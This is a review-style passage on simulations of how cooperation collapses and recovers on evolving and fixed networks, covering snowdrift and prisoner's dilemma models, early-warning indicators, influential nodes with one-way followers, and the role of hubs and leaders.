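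The condition does not contain the probability p, because p scales the chance of every link equally. This fits most of the simulations, in which p had little effect, but not those in which p was close to zero and cooperation failed. The condition also does not contain the intensity of selection, because it describes the limit in which that intensity approaches zero.

In that limit, (1 + δ) to the power of the payoff is close to 1 + δ × payoff, but this approximation is poor for a dense network. A cooperator earning 60 in the standard run has a weight of 1.82, but the approximation gives 1.60. The error is larger for a defector earning 90, who has a weight of 2.45, compared with the approximation's 1.90. The formula therefore understates the defector's advantage in dense networks.

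It also gives only the average balance between the strategies, not how often the population switches or how long a collapse lasts. In a related calculation for weak selection, prosperity rises with q and has no peak at an intermediate value, because cooperators and defectors build the same networks when payoffs hardly affect who becomes a role model. The trade-off between prosperity and stability appears only when cooperators cluster more than defectors do, which requires stronger selection.

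### Does the network have to change?

Yang and colleagues argued that the changing network is not necessary for the instability. They restored payoffs to the neutral model but let each newcomer link to m random players, regardless of its role model. Players played the snowdrift game, with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 1 − r for a cooperator facing a defector, 1 + r for a defector facing a cooperator, and 0 for mutual defection. Most of the runs described here used r = 0.2. Newcomers picked role models with probability proportional to payoff, after 0.00001 was added to every payoff so that they could still pick players who earned nothing.

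With 100 players and μ = 0.0001, this produced the long periods of cooperation and brief bursts of defection described earlier. The population spent almost the same share of time at each number of cooperators for m = 1 (which leaves the network in small pieces), m = 5, and m = 99 (which links everyone to everyone). The average number of links and the number of separate groups fluctuated with no visible relation to cooperation. Letting newcomers link to their successful role models as well as to random players also made almost no difference.

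This is good evidence that cooperation can collapse and recover without newcomers copying links, but weaker evidence that networks are unimportant, because the copying rule largely removes the effect of m. Payoffs in this model are roughly proportional to the number of links, so doubling everyone's links roughly doubles everyone's payoff. Under payoff-proportional copying, each player's chance of becoming the role model then stays the same. In Yang and colleagues' approximate equations, m appears in every payoff and cancels apart from the tiny added constant.

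Under the rule that Cavaliere and colleagues used, a defector's advantage over a cooperator with the same neighbours grows with the number of neighbours. With c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the defector is 5 per cent more likely to become the role model when each has five neighbours, and 2.7 times as likely when each has 99.

The snowdrift game also makes recovery much easier. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors earns 0.8 from each of its links, while the defectors together earn 1.2 per link. Newcomers therefore choose the cooperator about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if payoffs had no effect.

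A lone defector among cooperators also has an advantage, since it earns 1.2 per link and they earn about 1. The advantage disappears when cooperators fall to 80 per cent of the population, which is the game's usual equilibrium for r = 0.2. So many of these bursts are probably moves towards this mixed equilibrium, after which chance returns the small population to full cooperation. This would explain why the bursts contained more defectors when r was larger, since the equilibrium share of cooperators is 1 − r.

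The way Yang and colleagues counted instability includes such bursts. They added up three types of event.

- A transition takes the population from all cooperators to all defectors, or the other way round.
- A drop starts and ends with all cooperators and falls below N − L of them in between, without reaching all defectors.
- A raise starts and ends with all defectors and passes L cooperators in between, without reaching all cooperators.

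With N = 100 and L = 30, a drop counts only if the number of cooperators falls below 70, and a raise only if it rises above 30. Yang and colleagues give an example with 5 transitions, 3 drops and 5 raises, for a total of 13. A population with 13 drops and no transitions would have the same total, even though defectors never took over. The total also depends on L, because a fall to 80 cooperators counts when L is 10 but not when L is 30. Cavaliere and colleagues counted only complete switches, so the two papers' figures for instability are not comparable. Yang and colleagues warn against applying their count to other processes without adapting it.

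They found that the count depended strongly on r and hardly at all on m. Above r = 0.3, both the count and the population's total payoff fell as r increased. They compare this with the link between prosperity and instability in the earlier model, but the resemblance is loose because the game's payoffs changed here, whereas the earlier model kept the game the same and varied how many links newcomers copied.

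Yang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, their newcomers draw partners from the whole population, so every version of their network is in effect a denser or sparser sample of a well-mixed population. Newcomers in the model of Cavaliere and colleagues add links around the role model, and Yang and colleagues accept that this difference probably matters. Second, they also ran the prisoner's dilemma, with a different copying rule because payoffs can be negative. Cooperation was unstable there too, but defectors dominated when m was large.

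The second limit is more serious than their summary suggests, because it means that the number of links does matter in the game where cooperation is hardest to sustain. In the previous section's well-mixed donation game, with the same benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, even a modest preference for successful role models made the average recovery take 2.7 billion steps, whereas Cavaliere and colleagues saw repeated recoveries within 100 million steps. Local copying of links seems to explain the faster recoveries, because it lets cooperators form groups without defectors.

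Cooperation can collapse without a changing network, but in a prisoner's dilemma a changing network can allow it to recover. Yang and colleagues changed the game, the copying rule and the placement of links all at once in their main runs, so we can't tell from those runs how much the changing network contributes. A cleaner test would keep the donation game and the exponential weights, and vary only whether newcomers link around their role model or at random.

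### Warning signs before a collapse

If dense networks are easier to invade, a network's state might show that it is at risk before defectors take over. In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, Cavaliere, Guoli Yang and colleagues (2016) tested this in the same model without mutation. They let a network of cooperators develop for 1,000 steps, added one defector, and ran the model until one strategy disappeared. They repeated this 20,000 times for each value of q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, with several intensities of selection.

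Cooperators almost always survived over a wide range of q. Beyond a certain point, their chance of survival fell steeply but continuously, and this happened at a lower q when selection was stronger. With weak selection, survival was most likely at an intermediate q, which fits the earlier finding that switching was rarest around q = 0.6. A single cooperator added to a network of defectors was not certain to take over at any q. This matters less in the version with mutation, because new cooperators keep appearing until one succeeds.

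The idea for the warning signs came from research on tipping points. A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect known as critical slowing down. The researchers tracked four indicators.

| Indicator | How they measured it | Change as the risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | 1 divided by the number of steps until the defectors are gone | Falls |
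| Maximum size | Largest number of defectors during the invasion | Rises |
| σ* | Links between cooperators, counted twice, divided by links between cooperators and defectors, each added up over the invasion | Falls |
| Average degree | Average number of links per player | Rises |

They placed the collapse at the value of q where a single defector takes over half the time, and asked whether the indicators changed before that point. All four did, and the direction of change was the same under weak and strong selection. Average degree had the most consistent trend, while the other three changed more clearly when selection was stronger.

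An indicator can show a consistent trend without giving an early or accurate warning. To test accuracy, the researchers compared pairs of q values and scored how well a change in each indicator matched a fall in the survival of cooperation. A score of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 is worthless. They then repeated the test using only q values progressively further below the point of collapse.

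The indicators gave better warnings with strong selection (δ = 0.1) than with weak selection (δ = 0.005). Under weak selection, all of them were accurate only when the data included values of q above about 0.8, close to the collapse. σ* was generally the most accurate. Average degree was misleading at lower values of q, despite its consistent trend. In the published paper, Cavaliere and colleagues call the accuracy of the other indicators "moderate" even far from the collapse, but in the preprint they judged that under weak selection all the indicators signalled the risk poorly until the collapse was near.

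Part of the signal also comes from how the indicators are defined. When the defector takes over, the researchers set the return rate to 0 and the maximum size to the whole population, and they include these runs in the results. As takeovers become more common, both indicators have to get worse, even if recovery is no slower in the runs where cooperators survive. This part of the signal reflects collapses that have already happened in other runs.

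The chosen threshold is also reached late, so a population can collapse repeatedly while it still counts as far from the danger zone. If a mutant defector appears once in 10,000 steps and half of these mutants succeed, cooperation lasts only about 20,000 steps on average. If 1 per cent succeed, it lasts about a million steps, the same as in the neutral model.

The indicators track how vulnerable the network becomes as q rises. In the recurrent collapses of the original model, q stays fixed and each collapse starts with a random mutation. A low return rate could show that the next defector is likely to succeed, but not when that defector will appear. The researchers also ran the model with continuing mutation, and most of the indicators still detected the rising risk at a range of mutation rates.

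These measures would be harder to use outside a simulation. Maximum size and σ* require an observer to know who is defecting, and σ* also requires a record of who interacts with whom. Cavaliere and colleagues call this a "daunting task" and suggest starting with bacterial colonies, where an experimenter can add defecting cells and measure how long they last. Each test could cause the collapse it is meant to predict, and at their threshold half of the tests would.

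## How can one influential player bring down cooperation?

One influential player can bring down cooperation by defecting when nearly all of its neighbours cooperate. Its payoff then exceeds anything a cooperator can earn, and the players who observe it copy it simultaneously. Kim and colleagues found such breakdowns on a fixed network, so these breakdowns need a different explanation from the collapses in the previous section, where newcomers inherited links.

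### The model

The model has 1,024 players on a 32 by 32 grid whose opposite edges join, so everyone has eight neighbours. They play the simplified spatial game with temptation b. A player's score is its average payoff per neighbour, so more links don't automatically raise it. Everyone then copies the neighbour with the highest score. Kim and colleagues set μ to 0.001, but a mutant gets a random strategy, which half the time is the one it would have had anyway. Mutation therefore changes about one player every two steps.

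One player, the influential node, also has one-way links to about a fifth of the population, or roughly 205 players scattered over the grid. These followers treat it as a ninth neighbour. They play against it, count the result in their average and may copy it. The influential node earns nothing from those games and copies only its neighbours on the grid. Kim and colleagues had media figures in mind, and give the example of teenagers who start smoking under the influence of both friends and role models in the media.

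When the model was run at b = 1.3 without the one-way links, cooperation stayed close to 76 per cent, with small fluctuations. With the links, sudden drops interrupted this steady level. The links were the only difference between the runs, so they must be responsible for the drops.

### Why seven cooperating neighbours are enough

A cooperator scores at most 1, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If the influential node defects and m of its eight neighbours cooperate, it scores mb/8.

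| Cooperating neighbours | Score at b = 1.3 | Score at b = 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

The influential node needs seven cooperating neighbours to beat every possible cooperator at b = 1.3, but only six at b = 1.45. The threshold is b = 4/3, where six cooperating neighbours give it a score of exactly 1. Five would be enough only above b = 8/5, where cooperation dies out anyway.

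With six cooperating neighbours at b = 1.3, the influential node scores 0.98, and some followers may still switch. A cooperator with even one defecting neighbour on the grid scores at most 0.88, so a follower in an area with scattered defectors might see nobody who scores more than the influential node. A follower next to a cooperator who scores 1 would not switch. Once the influential node has seven cooperating neighbours, no cooperator can score high enough to prevent followers from switching.

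### A breakdown in four steps

Kim and colleagues show the whole grid at four consecutive time steps of one breakdown. These are steps 2,025 to 2,028 of the run, according to a co-author's lecture slides, *Dynamical systems on complex networks* (Holme, 2002).

1. The influential node is a defector with five cooperating neighbours and scores 0.81.
2. Seven of its neighbours now cooperate, and its score jumps to 1.14.
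3. Its neighbours and its followers copy it, so defectors appear all over the grid.
4. The followers' own neighbours start to defect.

The fourth step happens because a follower that has just switched to defection can also score highly. Its ninth neighbour, the influential node, defects, but if its eight grid neighbours cooperate, it scores 8 × 1.3/9, or about 1.16. This again beats every cooperator, so the players around it copy it.

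If three-quarters of the followers were cooperating, the third step alone can lower cooperation by about 15 percentage points. The fourth step can affect many more players, because about 87 per cent are followers or have a follower next to them. Cooperation actually falls by less than this, because followers close to each other or to existing defectors have fewer cooperators to exploit.

### Why cooperation comes back

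The influential node's success doesn't last, because its grid neighbours copy it too. One step later it has few or no cooperators left to exploit, its score collapses, and its followers start copying other neighbours.

The new defectors also return to cooperation. At b = 1.3, a single defector on an otherwise cooperative grid turns its eight neighbours into defectors, forming a three-by-three block. Each corner of the block has five cooperating neighbours and scores 0.81. The cooperator diagonally outside it scores 0.88, so the corner switches back. This leaves a plus shape of five defectors, whose four arms switch back a step later for the same reason. The original defector is then alone again, and the cycle restarts.

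Defection therefore declines after each spread but doesn't disappear, which helps explain why cooperation returns to 76 per cent rather than 100. At b = 1.45, the corners of the block score 0.91 and stay defectors. This fits the lower usual level of cooperation at that value, about 60 per cent.

Kim and colleagues averaged about a thousand breakdowns and found that the gap between current and usual cooperation shrinks exponentially. The recovery time is about 4.4 steps, when about 37 per cent of the gap remains, and after ten steps 10 per cent remains. Recovery is therefore slow only compared with the breakdown itself, which takes a step or two.

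### How long cooperation lasts between breakdowns

The waiting times between breakdowns follow a mixture of two exponential distributions, with time scales of about 8 and 1,945 steps at b = 1.3. Many breakdowns therefore come soon after the previous one, while the rest come after a long quiet period in which the risk of a breakdown at each step is about 1 in 1,945.

Kim and colleagues attribute the two scales to the interplay between the grid and the payoffs, without explaining it in detail. The short waits probably occur when one breakdown leads to another. The influential node is still a defector after a breakdown, and it can soon have seven cooperators around it again as they return to its neighbourhood. The single-defector cycle above would put it in this position every three steps, but other defectors interfere with that cycle on the real grid.

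The long waits also need an explanation. If the 76 per cent of players who cooperate were scattered at random, a defecting influential node would have at least seven cooperators among its eight neighbours 39 per cent of the time. If it also defected as often as everyone else, there would be a breakdown about every 11 steps.

Because players copy their neighbours, defectors end up next to each other rather than being scattered at random. At b = 1.3, for example, a long straight line of defectors between cooperators can hold its position. Each defector in the line has six cooperating neighbours and scores 0.98. The cooperators beside the line have neighbours further out who score 1, so they keep cooperating. An influential node in such a line could stay one cooperator short of the threshold for a long time, until a mutation or a nearby change of strategy turned one of the defectors next to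 it into a cooperator.

### Do shortcuts help or hinder recovery?

Kim and colleagues also added ordinary two-way links between random players, about 100 of them on the grid at p = 0.1. The longer waiting time fell from 1,945 steps to 993, while the shorter one stayed at about 8. They explain that long-range links speed up changes on the grid, so the influential node is among seven cooperators more often.

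The effect on recovery is harder to establish because the paper is inconsistent. According to the main text, shortcuts slow recovery at b = 1.3 and speed it up at b = 1.45, but the caption of the recovery-time graph gives the opposite result for both values. The paper's conclusion links slower recovery to high cooperation. Cooperation is higher at b = 1.3, so the conclusion agrees with the main text. This makes an error in the caption more likely but doesn't prove it.

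The proposed explanation is that when most players cooperate, a shortcut from a defector usually leads to a cooperator, giving the defector someone new to exploit and defection a new place to spread. This happens less often when cooperation is lower. The argument is incomplete, because a random link from a defector reaches a cooperator about 76 per cent of the time in one case and 60 per cent in the other, and it isn't clear why the effect should reverse between these values. The explanation looks weaker still when all shortcuts are counted, because about 36 per cent of random links join a cooperator to a defector when cooperation is at 76 per cent, but 48 per cent do when it is at 60 per cent.

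Masuda and Aihara found no such reversal in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*. They used 3,600 players without an influential node and replaced some local links with random ones, keeping everyone's number of neighbours the same. The more links they replaced, the faster the population settled, whether it ended up cooperating or defecting. At intermediate temptations, the faster populations also settled at lower levels of cooperation. They measured how long the population took to settle from a chosen starting point, not how long it took to recover from a breakdown.

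### What the breakdowns depend on

Mutation matters much less here than in the neutral model, where halving μ doubles the wait for a collapse. Kim and colleagues report that as μ shrinks, the waiting and recovery times approach finite values, and that μ = 0.001 is already close to this limit on their grid. They say mutation only prevents the population from getting stuck in a repeating cycle.

This cannot hold for arbitrarily small μ unless the repeating cycles contain breakdowns. Without mutation, a finite grid with a deterministic copying rule must eventually repeat itself. If the cycle it repeats contains no breakdown, one could occur only after a mutation, and the wait would grow as mutations became rarer. Kim and colleagues give no figures for other mutation rates, so their claim is best read as applying to the range they tried.

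The model behaved qualitatively the same when the influential node always defected, so this node doesn't have to change strategy to cause a breakdown. Followers copy it because of its score, which depends on how many of its neighbours cooperate. In *Emergence of cooperation induced by preferential learning*, by contrast, the sudden drops in cooperation start when a hub switches to defection.

The order in which players update matters much more. When Kim and colleagues had players update in random order, breakdowns still happened but were rarer and less dramatic. They mention this only in a note, without numbers, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the influential node has seven cooperating neighbours and players update one at a time. The node's score falls below 1 as soon as one of the seven copies it. On average, only about 26 of the 205 followers will have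 updated by then, whereas under simultaneous updating all 205 react to the same high score. The sudden, population-wide drop therefore depends heavily on simultaneous updating, which is hard to justify for most real populations.

The number of followers should also matter, although Kim and colleagues give results only for the case where about a fifth of players are followers. Cutting the number from 205 to 20 would reduce the share of players who are followers or have one next to them from 87 per cent to about 17 per cent. The same trigger would then cause a dip in cooperation that might be hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations.

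### Does unequal influence usually harm cooperation?

Later studies of unequal influence mostly measured average cooperation or the chance that cooperators take over, neither of which would reveal much about these breakdowns. Even if cooperation fell to zero every 1,945 steps and recovered at the usual speed, its long-run average would drop by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Unequal influence often helps cooperation on average. In *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Szolnoki and Szabó made a random half of the players on a grid much less likely to be copied, and cooperation rose. Making half the players slower to copy others had no relevant effect, nor did slowing copying equally in both directions along random links. The benefit therefore came from differences in how readily others copied a player, though the researchers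 could not find a simple explanation for it.

In *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2008) modelled players who all started with little influence and gained some each time another player copied them. A few players became far more influential than the rest, and cooperation rose in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Cooperators clustered around influential cooperators, who benefited from being copied. Influential defectors did not survive, because the neighbours who copied them also became defectors and could no longer be exploited.

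This feedback explains much of the difference from Kim and colleagues' model. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, each player's four neighbours both provide its payoff and copy it, so a defector directly lowers its own payoff when its strategy spreads. In Kim and colleagues' model, about 213 players can copy the influential node, but only eight of them affect its payoff. Feedback from those eight quickly ends its success, but by then its followers have already switched to defection. Influence seems to be most dangerous when a player's imitators are not the people who determine its payoff. Szolnoki and Perc add that influential players help cooperation only if they cooperate themselves.

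One-way relationships can also make cooperation easier to establish. Su and Plotkin (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions*, studied a donation game in which some players can help a neighbour who cannot help them back. Benjamin Allen joined them as a co-author for the journal version in 2022. They asked when a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. For large networks in which everyone has the same large number of neighbours, k, and payoffs have little weight, the condition is

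b/c > k(2 − d)²/(4 − 3d),

where d is the share of links that are one-way. With only two-way links, b/c must exceed k. The requirement is lowest when two-thirds of the links are one-way, at 8k/9, and returns to k when all of them are. The saving was larger in some real networks. In a sample of 1,726 Twitter users, the required ratio was 8.83 if the researchers treated every link as two-way. With the actual directions it was 6.47 or 3.06, depending on whether strategies spread in the same direction as help or the opposite one.

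These results are compatible with the breakdowns. Su and Plotkin's calculation follows one mutant until its strategy takes over or disappears, so it cannot show repeated collapses. The models also differ in how influence affects payoffs. A cooperator in Su and Plotkin's model loses c for every player it helps, including those who cannot help it back, while Kim and colleagues' influential node neither gains nor loses anything from its 205 followers. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) lets the network of who can observe and imitate whom change over time, but also ends each run once everyone cooperates or everyone defects.

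*Prisoner's dilemma on directed networks* (Ferreira, Lipowski and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to Kim and colleagues' set-up, since players collect payoffs only from the neighbours they observe, who need not observe them in return. It reports stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors over a range of temptations, but each figure is an average over many runs, which would smooth out breakdowns in individual runs. The networks also have no player as influential as in Kim and colleagues' set-up. If each of 10,000 players observes four others at random, the most-observed player has only about 13 observers.

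Simko and Csermely (2013), in *Nodes Having a Major Influence to Break Cooperation Define a Novel Centrality Measure*, ranked each player by how far cooperation falls when that player alone defects at the start. The ranking identifies who could cause a breakdown, but not how often breakdowns would recur. Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*, let players change their links, and highly connected cooperators emerged who sustained cooperation across the network. Cascades swung the population between almost complete defection and full cooperation before it settled at a high level of cooperation again.

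None of these studies repeats Kim and colleagues' experiment, so the evidence that a single one-way influence can cause recurrent breakdowns still comes mainly from their simulations.

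## What happens when several players have many followers?

When several players have many followers, cooperation can jump between multiple long-lasting levels, because each of these players can keep a large part of the network cooperating or defecting. A mutation by one of them at the right moment moves the whole population to another level. Unlike the influential node in the previous section, these players don't need one-way links.

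### Why two-way links still give unequal influence

A hub and its neighbours can copy each other, but the hub has more influence when players add up their payoffs from all their neighbours instead of averaging them. At b = 1.35, a cooperating hub with 100 cooperating neighbours earns 100, while a defector with eight links earns at most 10.8. If everyone copies their highest-scoring neighbour, the hub's neighbours copy the hub, but the hub copies only a neighbour that scores even higher, which is usually another hub.

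Defecting hubs get the same advantage from adding up payoffs, but they lose it once their neighbours copy them, as the influential node does. A cooperating hub keeps earning from the neighbours who copy it.

### Spikes and steps in real networks

In *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks* (2003), Holme, Trusina, Kim and Minnhagen ran the simplified spatial game on four networks of real social contacts. Three came from online contact (the communities pussokram.com and nioki.com, and a set of email exchanges) and had between about 29,000 and 50,000 people each. The fourth was a karate club with 34 members and 78 links. Players added up their payoffs, and everyone copied their highest-scoring neighbour at the same time. With probability μ, usually 0.001, a player took the opposite strategy.

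On a regular grid, cooperation in this game only fluctuates slightly or flickers rapidly. On the real networks, it spiked both up and down and jumped between quasi-stable states. Holme and colleagues plotted how often each level of cooperation occurred over 100 million steps and found several distinct peaks.

The positions and relative heights of the peaks did not depend on μ. This makes sense if a single mutation starts each move between levels, because doubling μ would then double the rate of moves both up and down and leave the share of time at each level unchanged.

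When cooperation was low on pussokram.com, defectors earned a lot, and about 40 per cent of all links joined a cooperator to a defector. When cooperation was high, cooperators earned more and defectors less.

### The same mutation at two different moments

The karate club is small enough to follow player by player. In one of its quasi-stable states, many members switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting because of three players. A is a cooperator with a high score. B is a defector with 17 links, the most in the club. M is a well-connected player linked to both A and B, who are not linked to each other.

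At first, M and many others are defecting. A has a high score, which leads M and many of the others to cooperate. This gives B more cooperators to exploit, so B outscores A, and they go back to defecting. The cycle then repeats.

Suppose B mutates into a cooperator at the first moment. It has only four cooperating neighbours, so it earns 4, while M earns 5.6 by defecting. B copies M and is a defector again one step later. M copies A, as it would have done without the mutation. The mutation changes the strategy of only one other player, who has two links.

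B's mutation at step 779,597 of the run has almost no effect. If B makes the same mutation one step later, everyone in the club cooperates at the following step, because M and the others have just become cooperators and the mutation removes the rich defector they were about to copy.

This example illustrates the mechanism but is not typical of the club, which spent most of its time with almost nobody cooperating.

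### Which players can move the population to another level

To test this on a larger scale, Holme and colleagues switched off mutation and let the network complete one of its repeating cycles. They then flipped one player's strategy, let the network settle again and compared the new level of cooperation with the old. They did this at four moments, each in a different quasi-stable state. Without a flip, cooperation shifted by at most 0.8 percentage points.

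Very few flips moved the population to another level. At every moment examined, each of the ten players whose flips changed cooperation most had at least 111 links. But many links did not guarantee a large effect, since on average only 5.5 of the ten best-connected players were among those ten.

The test also missed a move that happened in the full run, when cooperation went from about 65 per cent to its 35 per cent level after a single mutation. No flip at the four chosen moments led to that level. Strategies vary from step to step even within one quasi-stable state, so a test at one moment can't reveal every possible way out of it.

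This helps explain why the levels last so long even though mutations are common. With μ = 0.001, about 29 players mutate at every step on pussokram.com, but any particular hub mutates only about once in 1,000 steps. Some of those mutations have no lasting effect because of when they happen.

### Why it matters whether hubs are linked to each other

In a hypothetical example, two hubs have 50 followers each, and the followers have no other links. Everyone cooperates at first, with b at 1.5, and then one hub mutates into a defector.

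If the hubs are not linked, the defecting hub earns 75 and its 50 followers copy it. The other hub and its followers keep cooperating, so cooperation settles at about half the population. If the hubs are linked, the defecting hub earns 76.5 and the other hub earns 50. The second hub copies the first, its followers copy it a step later, and cooperation disappears.

Separate hubs therefore make intermediate levels of cooperation possible, while linked hubs tend to end up with the same strategy. In the real networks, the largest hubs had fewer links to one another than expected by chance. Each of the ten best-connected members of pussokram.com had on average 1.6 links to the other nine. When Holme and colleagues shuffled the links at random without changing how many each player had, the average rose to 6.0. It rose from 1.8 to 4.9 in the email network, but only from 1.2 to 1.9 in nioki.com.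 Citing unpublished work, they also report that the game produced spikes but no quasi-stable states on shuffled networks.

They then built networks of 20,000 players in which each newcomer linked to three existing players and was more likely to choose well-connected ones. This produces a scale-free network, in which most players have few links and a handful have very many.

| Change to the network | Effect on cooperation |
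|---|---|
| Remove links among a small number of top hubs | Steps and spikes, most like the real networks |
| Remove links among a larger set of hubs | More frequent steps between more levels, until the levels blur together |
| Add all missing links among the top hubs | No steps, but larger and longer spikes |

This is better evidence than the comparison between real networks because only the links among hubs changed. The paper explains the larger spikes by saying that a mutation by one of the linked hubs briefly increases the number of cooperators and slows the "restoration of cooperation". The authors presumably meant defectors, since cooperation would only need restoring if it had fallen.

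### How leaders emerge when players can change their links

Hubs can also emerge during the game. In *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (2005), Eguíluz, Zimmermann and colleagues started with 10,000 players, each with about eight random links. Players added up their payoffs from the simplified spatial game and copied their highest-scoring neighbour. A player who copied a defector then had probability p of replacing the link to that defector with a link to a random player, so the total number of links stayed the same.

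This rule lets defectors look for new cooperators to exploit, but it can also turn defectors into cooperators. A searching defector sometimes links to a cooperator who earns more than it does. It then copies that cooperator, who gains a cooperating neighbour. The more a cooperator earns, the more often this happens, so a few cooperators collect many links. Eguíluz and colleagues call a cooperator who earns more than all its neighbours a leader.

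A rich cooperator also keeps exploited neighbours cooperating. In a small example with b = 1.3, a cooperator earning 1 is linked to a defector earning 2.6 and a cooperator earning 3, so it copies the cooperator. Another cooperator is linked to the same defector but not to the cooperator earning 3, and it becomes a defector.

The population settles when no two defectors are linked and every exploited cooperator has a cooperating neighbour who earns more than the defector exploiting it. On average, over 90 per cent of players then cooperate, even when the temptation to defect is high, although this average excludes runs in which everyone ended up defecting. Defectors earn more than cooperators on average, but the richest player is always a cooperator.

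An earlier version of the model, by Zimmermann and colleagues, shows how many links the leaders end up with. The figures are averages over 30 runs with p = 1. A leader's payoff equals its number of links because all its neighbours cooperate. The last column is that payoff multiplied by b.

| Temptation b | Leader's links and payoff | Payoff of the best-connected defector | Leader's payoff if it defected |
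|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 25.8 | 12.9 | 29.7 |
| 1.35 | 40.5 | 15.8 | 54.7 |
| 1.55 | 54.1 | 18.3 | 83.9 |
| 1.75 | 56.9 | 22.8 | 99.6 |
| 1.95 | 72.1 | 27.4 | 140.6 |

The leader's neighbours keep cooperating because it earns at least twice as much as the best-connected defector. If the leader defects, they all see a defector that earns even more.

### How disturbing a leader sets off a cascade

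In *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks*, Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel trace cascades through an "imitation network" of who copies whom. Most cooperators copy a richer cooperator, who may copy an even richer one, and these chains end at a leader. In one run that Eguíluz and colleagues mapped, about half the population was in chains leading to the same player.

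1. A leader becomes a defector. This can happen because the researchers flip it, or because a defector who earns more than the leader happens to link to it.
2. The leader's neighbours copy it, then the players who copy those neighbours do the same, so defection moves down the chains.
3. Most defectors now have mainly defecting neighbours, so their payoffs fall. Cooperation drops to nearly zero.
4. Defectors replace their links to one another. Some of them reach a surviving cooperator who earns more than they do, and copy it. This cooperator gains followers and can become a new leader.

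Cooperation usually recovers through repeated rises and falls. As it rises, another defector becomes richer than the leading cooperator, and a new cascade starts. In the run where the researchers flipped the leader's strategy at step 500, with b = 1.7 and p = 1, cooperation went through several large swings before settling at a high level again. The earlier version of the model gave a similar result at b = 1.75 and p = 0.05. Flipping the strategy of a player who was not a leader usually caused only a short disturbance.

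Cascades also occurred before the population first settled, especially when b was high and players replaced links slowly. In these conditions, the leader gained followers slowly, and a defector could temporarily earn more than the leader. In one such run, nearly everyone was defecting around step 150, but one rich cooperator survived. Defectors looking for new partners kept linking to it, and cooperation was rising again by about step 200.

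Cooperation can return in these runs, but the papers show only individual examples of flipped leaders and don't report a recovery rate. Runs from a random start suggest that cooperation survives much more often in larger populations. At b = 1.6 and p = 0.01, 6 per cent of populations with 10,000 players ended in universal defection, compared with 80 per cent of those with 1,000 players. The basic model has no mutation, so a population can't leave that state.

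The lack of mutation also means cascades stop once the population has settled. When Zimmermann and colleagues added ongoing random strategy changes, cascades started without a deliberate flip and cooperation weakened. In the earlier version, cooperating leaders remained dominant when these changes were rare. More frequent changes made universal defection more likely, because cooperation needs enough time between shocks for a new leader to grow.

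### How often cooperation fails to return

*Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* gives failure rates for fixed scale-free networks. Marco Tomassini and colleagues let 10,000 players settle for 10,000 steps, then switched one to five cooperating hubs to defection. When players copied their most successful neighbour, cooperation failed to recover in about one run in ten. Switching a few random players had no effect on stability.

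More runs failed to recover when players used pairwise comparison instead. About one in six runs of the prisoner's dilemma and one in three of the snowdrift game did not return to their earlier level of cooperation. Some of these runs may have needed more time, because the researchers waited only 6,000 steps after switching the hubs, and under this rule cooperation sometimes recovered very late from the fall at the start of a simulation.

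The network's wider structure can matter as much as its hubs. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Community connectivity and heterogeneity*, compared an email network of 1,133 people at a Spanish university with a network of 10,680 people who had vouched for one another's encryption keys. They started with everyone cooperating, then turned the players who lay on the largest number of shortest paths between others into defectors. Players copied their most successful neighbour and never mutated.

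A single defector was enough to end cooperation on the email network if the temptation to defect was high, but on the encryption network about a quarter of the population had to defect. The email network's groups had many links to one another and no clear hubs. The encryption network's groups were loosely connected and most had a local hub, so defection usually stayed within the group where it started. Lozano and colleagues found the same contrast on artificial networks with these two structures.

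More defectors did not always do more damage on the email network. The researchers explain this with a network of 13 players in which one central player has three neighbours, each belonging to a separate group. If the central player defects, it earns 3b while its neighbours earn 3, so they copy it and everyone ends up defecting. If one of the neighbours also defects from the start, the central player earns nothing from that neighbour. Its payoff falls to 2b, and the other two neighbours copy it only if b is above 1.5.

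### When hubs protect cooperation and when they endanger it

Hubs usually raise the average level of cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) found more cooperation on networks where players had unequal numbers of links than in well-mixed populations, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Cooperation was highest when the hubs were also linked directly to one another, and lower when the links were randomized without changing how many each player had.

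*Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) reports the matching result that separating the hubs lowers cooperation. The players between two separated hubs keep changing strategy, and whenever they cooperate, they raise the defecting hub's payoff, which protects it from the cooperating hub on the other side. But *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) describes a danger of linking hubs directly, which is that a defecting hub can turn a cooperating hub into a defector.

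Both effects can occur on the same link, depending on how long the hub has been defecting. In the example with 50 followers per hub, a new defector could make the other hub defect because the new defector's own followers were still cooperating. Suppose instead that its followers already defect and that it is linked to two cooperating hubs whose followers cooperate. At b = 1.5 it earns only 3, while the other hubs earn at least 50 each, so it copies them and starts cooperating. One step later it earns 2 and its followers earn 1.5 each, so they copy it and cooperate too.

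Direct links between hubs can therefore raise the usual level of cooperation but also deepen sudden falls. This fits the model networks of Holme and colleagues, where adding such links kept cooperation high most of the time but produced larger spikes.

In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, hubs that update their strategies less often than other players help cooperation spread. Once such a hub cooperates, its neighbours have time to copy it, which raises its payoff. A hub that updates as often as everyone else may copy a defecting neighbour before this happens. A hub that rarely updates can also keep defecting for a long time, but its payoff falls as its neighbours copy it.

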